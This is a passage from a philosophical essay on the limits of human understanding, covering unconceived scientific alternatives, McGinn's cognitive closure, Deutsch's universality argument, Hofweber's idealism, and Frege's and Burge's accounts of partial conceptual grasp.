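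An alternative theory may also be familiar to one group of experts and unknown to another. *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics* (2019) discusses theories in which the particle that carries gravity has a small mass. Until about 1972 these were plausible rivals to general relativity, but philosophers and specialists in relativity did not notice them. Physicists then found that one version's predictions would differ noticeably from Einstein's however small the mass was, and that another version was violently unstable. Around 2010 physicists found new versions that made these theories plausible rivals again. So an expert's sense that a theory has no rivals may be out of date, or may depend on which colleagues she talks to.

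### Are scientists better at searching now?

One reply to Stanford is that science has changed. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber argue that a large, well-connected scientific community may be good at finding alternatives even if individual scientists are no more imaginative than Darwin was. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) accepts that modern communities are bigger and better funded, but he thinks they are worse at coming up with radical theories.

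Stanford's explanation is that scientists have lost much of their independence. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, many of them lived on private wealth and could study whatever they liked. Professional scientists depend on their colleagues' good opinion, and since the Second World War they have usually had to persuade a panel of those colleagues before starting a project. In one experiment he cites, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments higher than invented studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong.

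Younger scientists also have less control over what they work on. At the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, the median age at which researchers with PhDs won their first major grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. People under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17 per cent in 2003.

This is good evidence that modern funding favours cautious projects, at least in American medicine. It is weaker evidence that scientists think of fewer radical ideas, since they don't need a grant to have an idea. Stanford's cases also count against his explanation, because Darwin and Galton were wealthy men who didn't need a committee's approval, and they still missed the alternatives. The two sides disagree about what share of the serious alternatives a community finds, and nobody has measured it.

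Even if Godfrey-Smith and Forber are right, a better search would only help people reach later concepts sooner, and people still couldn't describe those concepts in advance.

Other critics question Stanford's reading of history. *Presume It Not* re-examines the work on heredity and argues that biologists have long known the danger of accepting a theory just because it is the best explanation available. Darwin called his theory of heredity a "provisional hypothesis". This weakens the charge that the scientists were overconfident, but they could have been modest about their theories and still failed to think of the alternative.

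The selection of cases is a more serious problem. People write more about theories that scientists later replaced, because they make better stories, than about theories that lasted, such as the theory that blood circulates. We can't estimate how often scientists miss something important from three theories of heredity and a few revolutions in physics. The encyclopedia entry concedes that history provides only fallible evidence.

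A third group of critics points out that parts of old theories survive. Fresnel's formula for light in moving water outlasted the ether, so physicists in 1850 were right about something even though they lacked Einstein's concepts. In his book, Stanford answers that people can identify the surviving parts only once they have the later theory. Rivat attempts to identify them in advance with a test for reliable terms. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, thinks that unconceived alternatives also help explain why science falls short when it does, while the mere fact that many old theories were false cannot.

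The survival of old results is a good reason to trust much of present science, but it doesn't make new concepts less likely. Fresnel's formula survived unchanged, yet Laue's explanation of it depended on Einstein's new ideas about time.

### What a failed search can show

The philosopher Richard Dawid has proposed a way to argue that a theory has few unconceived alternatives. According to *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), his "No Alternatives Argument" applies when scientists have looked hard for an alternative for a long time and found none. Their failure is some evidence that few alternatives exist.

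How much evidence it provides depends on how likely they were to succeed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a theory has a serious rival, and that a generation of searching would have a 60 per cent chance of finding one if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability that there is no rival rises to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

Now suppose that any rival would depend on a concept nobody has, so the search had only a 5 per cent chance of finding it:

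0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

Scientists can now learn almost nothing from the same failure. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) calls unconceived alternatives the "obvious vulnerability" of this kind of reasoning, and the calculation shows that it is most vulnerable to those that need new concepts. More data of the kind that supports the accepted theory won't help, because an unconceived rival may fit those data just as well.

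Searching for rival theories is worthwhile even for people who believe the accepted one, because not having found a rival is no reason for confidence if nobody has looked. Dellsén's *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* discusses Stanford's contrary argument that such people have little reason to encourage work on radical alternatives.

Later scientists will therefore probably use some concepts that nobody has today, especially over centuries. It is much harder to predict which subjects will need them. Unexplained observations are the obvious place to look, but people can't tell from the observations alone whether explaining them will take a new concept. The odd motion of Uranus was explained by another planet, while Mercury's required a new theory of space and time. The speeds of the outer stars in galaxies could turn out to be like either case.

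## Could some knowledge lie beyond every human mind?

People in 2400 will probably have concepts that nobody has now, but a patient tutor could presumably teach them to someone alive today. Teaching could not get a human past cognitive closure, Colin McGinn's term in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) for a permanent limit on what a kind of mind can grasp. These limits differ between kinds of mind, and monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp what it is to be an electron.

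McGinn stresses that a property can be ordinary even if it seems mysterious to minds that cannot grasp it. He imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has sensed, as the philosopher David Hume thought human ideas were. Such a mind might notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and wonder why. It could never find out, because it could not form the concept of a molecule.

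McGinn took much of this picture from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who divides unanswered questions into "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, and "mysteries", which they are not. Chomsky thinks the abilities that make people good at some intellectual tasks may make them bad at others. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he regards such limits as a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology. The paper also cites Jerry Fodor, who held that any finite mind has a structure that restricts what it can think. This fits his view that learning never adds to what a mind can express, since a stock of concepts fixed at birth might well be incomplete.

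Human brains almost certainly have limits of some kind, but people can sometimes get round their limits. Human legs have a top speed, for example, yet people have travelled to the Moon. To show that a particular question is a mystery that no human could solve, someone has to explain why people can't get round the limit involved.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn tries to do this for the question of how the brain produces conscious experience. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, P, explains conscious experience, which would otherwise be a miracle. He then argues that there are two places to look for P and that neither leads to it.

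People can examine their own experience or study the brain. Someone with toothache can tell that it throbs, but nothing about the throbbing shows how it depends on nerve cells. A surgeon who opens a skull finds things with shapes, colours and positions, and McGinn cannot imagine any feature of that kind explaining why the patient feels pain.

He accepts that scientists often go beyond what they can see. He suggests that they arrived at the concept of a molecule by thinking of something like a visible object but much smaller. But scientists introduce such concepts to explain their observations, and what they observe in a brain is physical. Further physical concepts will always be enough to explain it, so scientists will never have a reason to introduce P.

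McGinn also has an argument about bats, which find their way by listening for echoes. A general theory of how brains produce experience would explain what a bat experiences, and he thinks nobody could understand the theory without knowing what those experiences are like. Humans cannot know this, so they could at best have a theory of human experience.

McGinn thinks a cleverer human would be no better at explaining consciousness. He thinks the explanation may be quite simple, and that people miss it because of the type of problem it is rather than its size. He leaves open whether a very different kind of mind could solve it. Even if one could, humans could still be permanently unable to.

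The argument has a gap, because McGinn considers his two sources of evidence separately. Researchers who study consciousness combine them, recording people's brain activity while those people report what they see or feel. A new concept could enter science as an explanation of how the activity and the reports are connected. McGinn concludes that studying the brain alone will not lead to P, but he needs to show that combining the two sources will not lead to it either. He also says that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from either perception or introspection. He uses this to imagine a mind, perhaps God's, that could solve the problem, but humans have mathematical concepts too, so they may also be able to form other concepts that come from neither source.

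Thomas Nagel, whose work McGinn builds on, calls his own position fairly close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism". Nagel's attitude seems more reasonable, because McGinn explains well why the problem is hard but gives a much weaker reason for thinking it will stay unsolved.

### Being baffled and being shut out

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two conditions. People are representationally closed to something if they can never produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they can never get an intuitive feel for it, even when they have it. McGinn describes a head that "spins in theoretical disarray", which is evidence of psychological closure, but concludes that people are representationally closed.

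Boudry and his colleagues use the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, to show how the two come apart. To make a cube, take two squares and join their matching corners. To make a tesseract, take two cubes and join *their* matching corners, in a direction at right angles to the other three. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so for the tesseract:

corners: 8 + 8 = 16

edges: 12 + 12, plus 8 joining the corners = 32

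faces: 6 + 6, plus 12 between matching edges = 24

Hardly anyone can picture a tesseract as they picture a cube. But someone who follows the mathematics can use the idea, work out its consequences and see why they hold, so they understand it reasonably well. Quantum mechanics is a harder case. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it.

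The accusation is only partly fair to McGinn. His 1989 argument is about whether people could ever form the concept of P, not just about how confused they feel. But he relies on bafflement at an important step, when he asks readers to imagine a visible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery and predicts that they will fail. People failed in the same way with other ideas that later became routine. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who notes that a moving Earth, or solid objects that are mostly empty space, once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn's argument fails, not that they have shown human minds are open to everything.

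### How far can tools extend a mind?

Boudry and colleagues think pessimists are wrong to focus, as they usually do, on what a single brain can do on its own, because people stopped relying on unaided brains long ago. Nobody can sense X-rays, but film makes them visible. Nobody can work out the behaviour of the Earth's climate in their head, but a community with mathematics and computers can model it. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle detected in 2012, but the community as a whole does.

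Metaphors also extend minds, and people can build one metaphor on another. Newton explained how a planet can stay in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired horizontally from a high mountain, so fast that the Earth curves away beneath it as it falls. Once people were used to the idea of planets going round the Sun, Ernest Rutherford could use the solar system as a picture of the atom. Physicists later replaced his picture, but it helped them and their students reach a better one.

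To show how risky it is to predict the limits of human understanding, Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that humans had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects, and so would never understand curved space-time. Humans have since come to understand it, although their brains have changed little.

Boudry and colleagues want pessimists to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would help with a supposed mystery. They also argue that McGinn would have to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that human minds cannot explain it. If there are limits, they expect science to slow down gradually rather than stop suddenly.

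A pessimist can reply that every tool has to present its results in a form the human brain can use. X-ray film does this by converting a pattern of X-rays into a pattern of light and dark that is still informative, but some truths might be lost in any such conversion. Collaboration also helps only if the collaborators have suitable abilities to combine. For example, a thousand chimpanzees working together are probably no closer to quantum theory than one chimpanzee alone.

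Nobody can prove either that every possible tool would fail or that some tool will always succeed. This lack of proof counts against McGinn's confidence, since he called the link between mind and brain "an ultimate mystery" in 2000, according to Closer To Truth.

### Nine-year-olds and chimpanzees

*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out a more general argument of Nagel's, which doesn't depend on consciousness. Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They cannot understand some truths that we can, such as many truths of mathematics. Beings might exist who are as far beyond us as we are beyond these people, and they might understand truths that we never could. These truths would hold whether or not such beings existed, so reality may contain things that humans cannot conceive of.

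A reader of the website AskPhilosophers doubted a version of this example, in which nine-year-olds cannot understand Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. The reader wrote that real nine-year-olds are clever and may lack only time and information. It is unclear what somebody with a nine-year-old's brain could learn in a hundred years of good teaching. Nagel can stipulate that his imagined people would never succeed, but he would then be assuming the kind of barrier the example was meant to make plausible.

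Other animals are a safer comparison, because nobody thinks that a dog would understand electrons if it lived longer. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has argued that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. According to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the physicist David Deutsch replied that accepting this is like going back to a belief in magic. That reply doesn't work against McGinn's version of the claim, in which the explanation is natural but humans can't reach it, just as electrons are natural but dogs can't understand them.

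A better reply is that humans, unlike other animals as far as anyone knows, can combine symbols without limit. People can build endlessly many sentences from a few thousand words, including sentences about things their ancestors never encountered. Boudry and colleagues compare other animals to an adding machine, which can do only a few fixed tasks, and humans to a general-purpose computer, which can run any program that fits in its memory. On this view, humans differ from chimpanzees in kind, so we can infer little about our own limits from theirs.

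This weakens the analogy but does not refute it, because a system can produce endlessly many things and still leave others out. Someone who starts with 2 and can only add can produce 4, 6, 8 and so on for ever, but will never reach 3. To show that human thought leaves nothing out, an optimist needs to argue that people have the right starting materials as well as a way of combining them.

### Deutsch's argument from universal computers

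Deutsch, who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, offers such an argument. In Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, it is a reply to the worry that future artificial minds might think so well that humans would be like insects to them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other.
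3. Human brains have such a set.
4. Humans can therefore think anything that any other thinker can, given enough time and memory.

The second step is a well-established result about ordinary computers. Piantadosi builds logic and numbers from two operations, which shows how small a universal set can be. The third step is also plausible, since a person with a pencil, enough paper and a list of instructions can carry out any program by hand. Deutsch adds that technology can make up any difference in speed or memory. He told an interviewer that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery" (quoted in Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*).

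A person could carry out a computation without understanding it. Suppose a far superior mind is a computer program, and a clerk works through it by hand, one step per second. A billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second, would take her about 32 years. If she finished, she would have written down the superior mind's answer, but she might have no idea what it meant. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any Chinese.

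Deutsch could reply that the clerk and her paper together understand the answer, or that she would understand it if the extra memory were part of her brain. That may be true, but it changes the question, because on Edward's reading of Nagel, a person whose mental abilities improved that much would no longer count as one of "us". Nagel and Deutsch could agree about what would happen but would disagree about whether a greatly enlarged human mind is still a human mind, which is partly a matter of definition.

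### Does mathematics share the limits of its makers?

The computer scientist and physicist David Wolpert is unimpressed by the power of human symbols. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he points out that every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and that every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Ordinary language has the same form, and so does people's whole picture of the universe, because they express their physics in this mathematics.

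Wolpert suspects that people notice only the part of the universe that fits the system they evolved for talking to each other, although the universe might also fit that system by lucky coincidence. An ant whose theory of the world consisted of scent trails might be as impressed as people are by how much of its world the theory explained. Wolpert also gives the example of the paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot even conceive of asking a question. People may be equally unable to imagine something else they would need to understand reality, as basic as questions and answers.

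Wolpert supports this with some statistics. As far as anyone can tell, every other species lacks the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that if all n cases examined so far have had some feature, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one has it is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With a billion species, this gives humans about a one-in-a-billion chance of having no such deficiency. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude. It also leads to false conclusions. No other species can do long division, so the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans can't either.

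The comparison with ants has a weakness too. Scent trails help ants do what they evolved to do, whereas people have used mathematics to predict how atoms and galaxies behave, which their ancestors didn't need to know to survive. This suggests that mathematics captures more than a human point of view. It doesn't show that mathematics captures everything, and Wolpert could reply that people would not notice what it missed.

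Any language of this form provably leaves some decimals undescribed. All its possible sentences can be numbered, starting with the shortest and sorting those of equal length alphabetically. In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can contain every decimal between 0 and 1. Given any list of such decimals, we can construct a decimal whose first digit differs from that of the first entry, whose second digit differs from that of the second entry, and so on, using only the digits 4 and 5. This decimal differs from every entry in at least one digit, so it is not on the list. Any one language therefore has too few sentences to describe every decimal individually.

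But a schoolchild can understand what kind of thing the missing numbers are, because each is an endless row of digits, like the decimal part of pi. The proof shows that there are too many numbers to describe one by one, not that any of them requires a concept people can't have.

Wolpert recognises that his own essay is a finite string of symbols, so if he is right, it may be missing something that would overturn its argument. He does not think this is a reason to ignore the argument, since mathematicians also work with systems they cannot prove free of contradictions.

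### Too long or too alien?

Limits of memory and time are easier to demonstrate than conceptual limits. Edward imagines a child who can play chess and sees a player resign. The winner explains on the board how he could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child cannot follow, even though she knows what a king, a move and a checkmate are and so has every concept in the explanation.

The loser would have replied three times before the final move. If there were three sensible choices each time, the child would have to consider 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lines of play, and with 30 legal choices each time there would be 27,000. She could easily check any one line, and she could write them all down and check them in turn. But she can't keep enough of them in mind to see why the loser had no escape.

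Edward uses this against the idea that sharing concepts is enough for understanding. Superior beings might state a truth using only human concepts, and we might still be unable to follow it. Davidson's argument about translation does not rule out this possibility, because we might be able to translate every sentence of an explanation and still not understand it.

The two kinds of limit are also connected, because a new concept can make a long explanation short. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover it if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. An ordinary chessboard has 12,988,816 coverings, so trying arrangements by hand is impractical. But every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the two missing squares have the same colour. The remaining board has 32 squares of one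 colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover it.

Someone who had never thought of colouring the squares could understand the question and, in principle, answer it by trying every arrangement. Her explanation would be impossibly long, but the idea of colouring would shorten it to two sentences. So people who find an explanation too long to follow may be missing a concept that would shorten it. Deutsch's exception for speed and memory is large, because extra memory would help her finish the search but would not necessarily give her the idea that makes it unnecessary.

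### Could there be a fact that no human can state?

Both sides so far have assumed that it makes sense to talk about facts that humans could never express. In an essay on idealism, Hofweber (2017) argues that human minds are central to reality, a conclusion he admits should seem somewhat absurd. His argument depends on what people mean when they talk about facts in general.

Hofweber thinks that when people talk about facts, they are often summing up a long list of possibilities, each expressed by a sentence in their own language. For example, someone who says that Mary believes something false means that either Mary believes that snow is black and it isn't, or she believes that Paris is in Spain and it isn't, and so on. This differs from the natural view that facts are things that exist whether or not anyone can grasp them, and that some may be beyond every human mind.

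On this reading, the claim that there is a fact no human can state means that either snow is white and no human can state that snow is white, or grass is green and no human can state that grass is green, and so on through every sentence people could form. Each item is false, because stating it includes stating the fact that supposedly no human can state. So there are no facts that humans cannot state.

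This argument is ingenious, but it seems too easy. Suppose squirrels had a simple language for talking about nuts and trees. A squirrel philosopher could use the same argument to conclude that squirrels can state every fact, although they could not state that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Hofweber could answer that we can name a fact the squirrels miss, while nobody can name one that we miss. But the squirrel philosopher could also have said that nobody can name a fact that squirrels miss. The argument may show that people cannot describe their own limits with the ordinary word "fact", but it does not show that they have no limits.

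If facts are more like the fish, Hofweber thinks the best account is what he calls the sub-algebra hypothesis. The facts humans can represent would form a part of reality that seems complete from the inside. In a 2017 essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, he compares this part to the integers, the positive and negative whole numbers and zero. Adding, subtracting or multiplying integers always gives another integer, so someone who knew only these operations would never have a reason to suspect there were numbers such as one half. Similarly, people might never find any sign of the rest of reality in ordinary life or science. He therefore recommends humility to philosophers who try to say what reality as a whole is like, but not to those engaged in ordinary inquiry.

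Hofweber and McGinn disagree about whether people could notice a limit on human knowledge. In Hofweber's picture, the hidden facts leave no trace in everyday science. In McGinn's, they leave a conspicuous gap, because people can ask how the brain produces consciousness but can't reach the answer. Similarly, someone who knew only the integers could divide 6 by 3 but would find no answer to 1 ÷ 2. If McGinn is right, people could at least have evidence that something was missing.

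### Evidence without an example

If anyone stated and understood a truth, it would not be beyond every human mind. People can therefore only refer to a truth that is beyond every human mind without understanding it, as McGinn does with the letter P. Naming P does not show that humans cannot understand it, or even that it exists.

But people can sometimes prove that a thing exists without being able to identify it, so the lack of an example isn't evidence that there are no such truths. If a city has far more inhabitants than any of them has hairs, at least two must have the same number of hairs, though nobody knows which two. An argument for a permanent barrier would have to be similarly indirect.

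A detailed theory of how humans form concepts could give us reason to think that some knowledge lies beyond every human mind. If psychologists knew which concepts humans can build, they might find that explaining some phenomenon requires a concept outside that range. Chomsky hoped for such a science, but nobody has come close to it. The failure of past attempts to explain a phenomenon is much weaker evidence, and McGinn himself calls it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

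Contact with other minds would be more informative. Wolpert suggests that people might one day learn about their limits by asking other species on Earth, extraterrestrials, or cleverer biological or artificial successors. If one of them said that there are things humans cannot conceive of, that alone would be weak evidence, since the speaker might be mistaken or a poor teacher. The evidence would be stronger if these beings used a theory to make predictions that humans could check, and regularly taught it to their young, while human students with good tools and plenty of time kept failing to learn it.

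The teachers would then have to find out where the students went wrong. If the students could follow each step separately but lost track of the whole, like the child watching the chess game, the obstacle would probably be length. If they could not follow even the first step after many different explanations, a conceptual limit would become more likely. If even one human learned the theory, that would show the barrier was not permanent.

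## How can anyone tell whether an idea is fully grasped?

Teachers cannot tell whether students have learned a theory just by asking them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain something in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested for it. Participants first learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally they rated their understanding again.

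People rated their understanding of mechanisms more highly before writing explanations than afterwards. Someone who has used zips since childhood may find, when she tries to write it down, that she can't explain how the slider locks the teeth together. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms by more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that the ratings didn't fall only because people become more modest when asked the same thing twice. Other researchers have since found this illusion of understanding in experts, novices and children.

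*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts work together. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people also wrongly assume that if they understand what they can observe in nature, they understand the mechanism behind it.

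Some apparent overconfidence is due to chance. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes this point about the related finding that unskilled people overrate their skills. Some people do badly on a test partly through bad luck, so a sensible estimate of their ability will look too high compared with their score. Researchers disagree about how much of the finding luck explains. Luck is less of a problem for Rozenblit and Keil's result, because they compared people's ratings with the same people's later ratings, not with a test score.

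Trying to explain something is an easy and fairly good way to check whether one understands it, but it exposes only the gaps that the person explaining can recognise. If Rømer had written out how to calculate when an eclipse of Io really happened, he would have found nothing missing, because he assumed the eclipse had a single true time.

### When the teacher is fooled too

A second person can make it harder to tell whether an idea is grasped. In *Double Illusion of Transparency*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls telling people in an online chat that Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, was the secret of the universe. One listener agreed enthusiastically and repeated the phrase to others. When this man failed to follow a later argument, Yudkowsky went back through the ideas it depended on, one at a time, and eventually found that the man could not use the theorem to calculate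 the probability that a yellow fruit is a banana.

The man kept confusing two probabilities. Suppose a crate holds 100 fruits, of which 10 are bananas. Nine of the bananas are yellow, and so are 27 of the other fruits. The probability that a banana is yellow is 9/10, but the probability that a yellow fruit is a banana is much lower:

9 / (9 + 27) = 0.25

Yudkowsky mistakenly assumed that his words conveyed what he meant, and that the man meant the same thing when he repeated them. Each took the other's agreement as a sign that the explanation had worked. This is Yudkowsky's memory of one conversation, but a reader described a similar experience taking some gifted 13-year-olds through Cantor's proof about infinite lists. They seemed to follow every step, but at the conclusion they cried, "But infinity is infinity!"

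The banana problem exposed the misunderstanding because the listener could not answer it by repeating what he had heard. But someone can solve problems correctly without fully grasping the idea. Brewster got the right answers from Fresnel's formulas while thinking they described groups of rays.

### Three ways to test for grasp

Some philosophers of science have doubted that understanding can be tested. Carl Hempel thought that anything in understanding beyond the logical relation between a theory and what it explains was only psychological. Michael Scriven replied in 1962 that understanding is no more subjective than knowledge, since both "are, in fact, tested in examinations". In *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) agree with Scriven to the extent that they treat understanding as an ability. Only a person can understand something, although a theory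 can explain it without anyone paying attention.

De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, propose that for a theory to be intelligible to scientists, they must be able to recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, someone who grasps the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a gas in a sealed container will make the molecules hit the walls harder and more often because they move faster, so the pressure will rise. A student who can only put numbers into the gas equation would get the same answer without seeing why to expect it.

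Another test is whether someone can say what would happen if things were different. The philosopher James Woodward puts this ability at the centre of explanation. In a toilet cistern, for example, a float rises with the water and shuts off the supply. Someone who understands this can predict that the cistern will overflow if the float fills with water and sinks, and that it will stay empty if the float sticks at the top. Memorising the names of the parts probably isn't enough to make these predictions.

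Questions like this could have exposed Brewster's mistake. A ray theorist would class circularly polarized light with common light. If a teacher had thought to ask Brewster what Fresnel's rhomb would do to circularly polarized light, the teacher might have learned more than from any number of questions about brightness.

A person can also show their grasp of an idea by explaining why rival accounts fail. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little of that side. A wave theorist who thought Foucault's experiment with water had refuted the counting of rays knew the right theory but was wrong about why it was better. This test probably comes closest to checking whether someone sees why an idea holds. But it can only use rivals that people have thought of, so a physicist in 1850 could have passed by explaining why Newton's particle theory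 failed.

The standard for understanding has also changed. Lord Kelvin's test for understanding a subject in physics was "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" Laue derived Fresnel's formula from Einstein's rule for adding speeds but had no mechanism for it, so by Kelvin's standard he did not understand it. De Regt and colleagues report that quantum theory ended the hope of finding a mechanical model for everything. Erwin Schrödinger still insisted in 1928 that people cannot understand what they cannot picture in space and time, but Werner Heisenberg disagreed. De Regt and Dieks allow for such changes by making their criterion depend on the skills of the scientists concerned.

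A person can pass all three tests on a false theory, because the tests measure how well the person grasps the theory, not how accurately it describes the world. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt argues that scientists often gain understanding from models that are unrealistic or completely fictional. Lorentz presumably grasped the theory of the ether as well as anyone has grasped anything in physics.

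### Frege's mist

People may also use a concept successfully for centuries before anyone grasps it clearly. The German logician Gottlob Frege thought this had happened with number. In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884), he complains that most mathematicians could not say what the number one is. They thought the subject too easy to need study, so they lacked what he called the first condition of learning, knowing that one does not know.

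One of his examples is a proof by Leibniz that 2 + 2 = 4. Leibniz defined 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1, and 4 as 3 + 1. With the brackets written in, his proof becomes:

2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1)

(2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4

The definitions alone don't justify the step from the first line to the second. The step also requires a general law, that a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c, which Leibniz missed because he left out the brackets. He was a great mathematician and could add two and two, but he had not seen everything the answer depends on.

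Frege held that concepts have no history. He thought that a so-called history of a concept is really a history of people's knowledge of it or of the meanings of words. In his view, it may take centuries of work to free a concept from what hides it and know it "in its purity". Pedriali (2017), in *Sense, incomplete understanding, and the problem of normative guidance*, quotes Frege's image of less competent thinkers seeing the same meanings "as if through a mist". According to Burge (1992), Frege thought that misunderstandings built into ordinary mathematical practice had kept people from seeing the basic notions correctly.

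Frege hoped that his own account of number would largely settle the question. He defined numbers using collections, and in a later book he adopted a rule that every concept has a collection of the things that fall under it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the concept "collection that is not a member of itself". The collection of all dogs falls under this concept, because it is not a dog. Frege's rule implied that there was a collection of all such collections. But that collection would be a member of itself if and only if it was not, so the rule led to a contradiction.

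Frege had examined the concept of number more carefully than almost anyone, but he had been wrong about how clearly he understood it. In 1884 he had given a warning that applied to his own case, that mathematicians who trust a definition because they have met no contradiction must be prepared for one that brings down the whole building.

### Thinking with a concept one only partly understands

The American philosopher Tyler Burge developed the idea of partial grasp in a 1979 paper. In his best-known example, a man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts this. Burge thinks it is natural to say that the man had a false belief about arthritis, and he could have had that belief only if he already had the concept. On Abath's account of such cases, the man partly knew what arthritis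 is.

Burge then imagines a community where doctors also use the word "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. A man there who is exactly like the first, down to his brain cells, says the same sentence, and it is true. He is not thinking about what we call arthritis, because nobody around him has that concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* draws the general lesson that the thoughts a person can have depend partly on their surroundings. A person can therefore think with a concept without knowing everything about what it applies to.

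Not everyone accepts that a concept can be only partly grasped. Rattan (2010), in *Intellect and Concept*, discusses an objection from the philosopher Kent Bach, who sees how someone can use a *word* they only partly understand, but not how understanding a *concept* could involve more than having it. Pedriali argues that even Frege should have rejected the idea of a misty grasp, because on Frege's own principles, anyone unsure of a meaning's logical features has grasped a different meaning or none.

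Bach's objection seems too quick. Most people can tell whether a short argument is valid, but few can define validity correctly. They can think with the concept and still learn something about it from a logician's definition. Similarly, in 1545 the mathematician Girolamo Cardano looked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 40. He found 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15, whose product is 25 − (−15) = 40. Cardano thought the result useless and could not have said what a number whose square is negative might be. *Incomplete Understanding of Complex Numbers* argues that he had nevertheless acquired the concepts of such numbers and of how to add and multiply them.

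The man with arthritis could rely on doctors who understood the word better than he did, but the first people to use a new concept have no experts to rely on. Burge's example of this is the derivative, which measures how steep a curve is at a point. To find it for the curve x², early users of the calculus increased x by a tiny amount o and divided the rise by o:

((x + o)² − x²) / o = 2x + o

They then dropped the o, which left 2x. The philosopher George Berkeley objected that o had to be nonzero when they divided by it and zero when they dropped it. Nineteenth-century mathematicians removed the difficulty by defining the derivative as the value that 2x + o approaches as o shrinks. On Burge's view, Newton and Leibniz had been thinking about the same derivative all along.

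The philosopher Sheldon Smith denies that their use of the symbols settled on one thing. It is easy to see how this could happen. Someone could also measure steepness by taking a point on each side:

((x + o)² − (x − o)²) / 2o = 2x

The two methods agree on every smooth curve. But at the bottom of a V-shaped graph, the first gives different answers from the left and the right, so it yields no derivative, while the second gives zero. If Newton's practice with smooth curves fits both, it is hard to say which concept he partly grasped. Gandon (2023), in *Sheldon Smith on Newton's Derivative*, defends Burge's example and argues that Smith has misread him.

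### Did Rømer and Einstein share a concept?

If Frege's picture is right, Rømer and Einstein had the same concept of simultaneity, but Rømer did not fully grasp it and wrongly assumed that all observers agree on which events happen at the same time. On the rival view, this agreement was part of what Rømer meant by "at the same time", and Einstein replaced Rømer's concept with a new one.

Nothing Rømer did could decide between these readings. When the Earth is moving straight towards or away from Jupiter, the two are about 763 million kilometres apart. In Einstein's theory, an observer moving with the Earth and an observer at rest relative to the Sun disagree about which moment in Paris matches an eclipse there. The disagreement is the distance times their relative speed, divided by c²:

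763,000,000 km × 30 km/s ÷ (300,000 km/s)² ≈ 0.25 s

Rømer was arguing about delays of several minutes, so a quarter of a second did not affect his argument. His use of "at the same time" was consistent with either observer's version, just as Newton's practice was consistent with both ways of measuring steepness.

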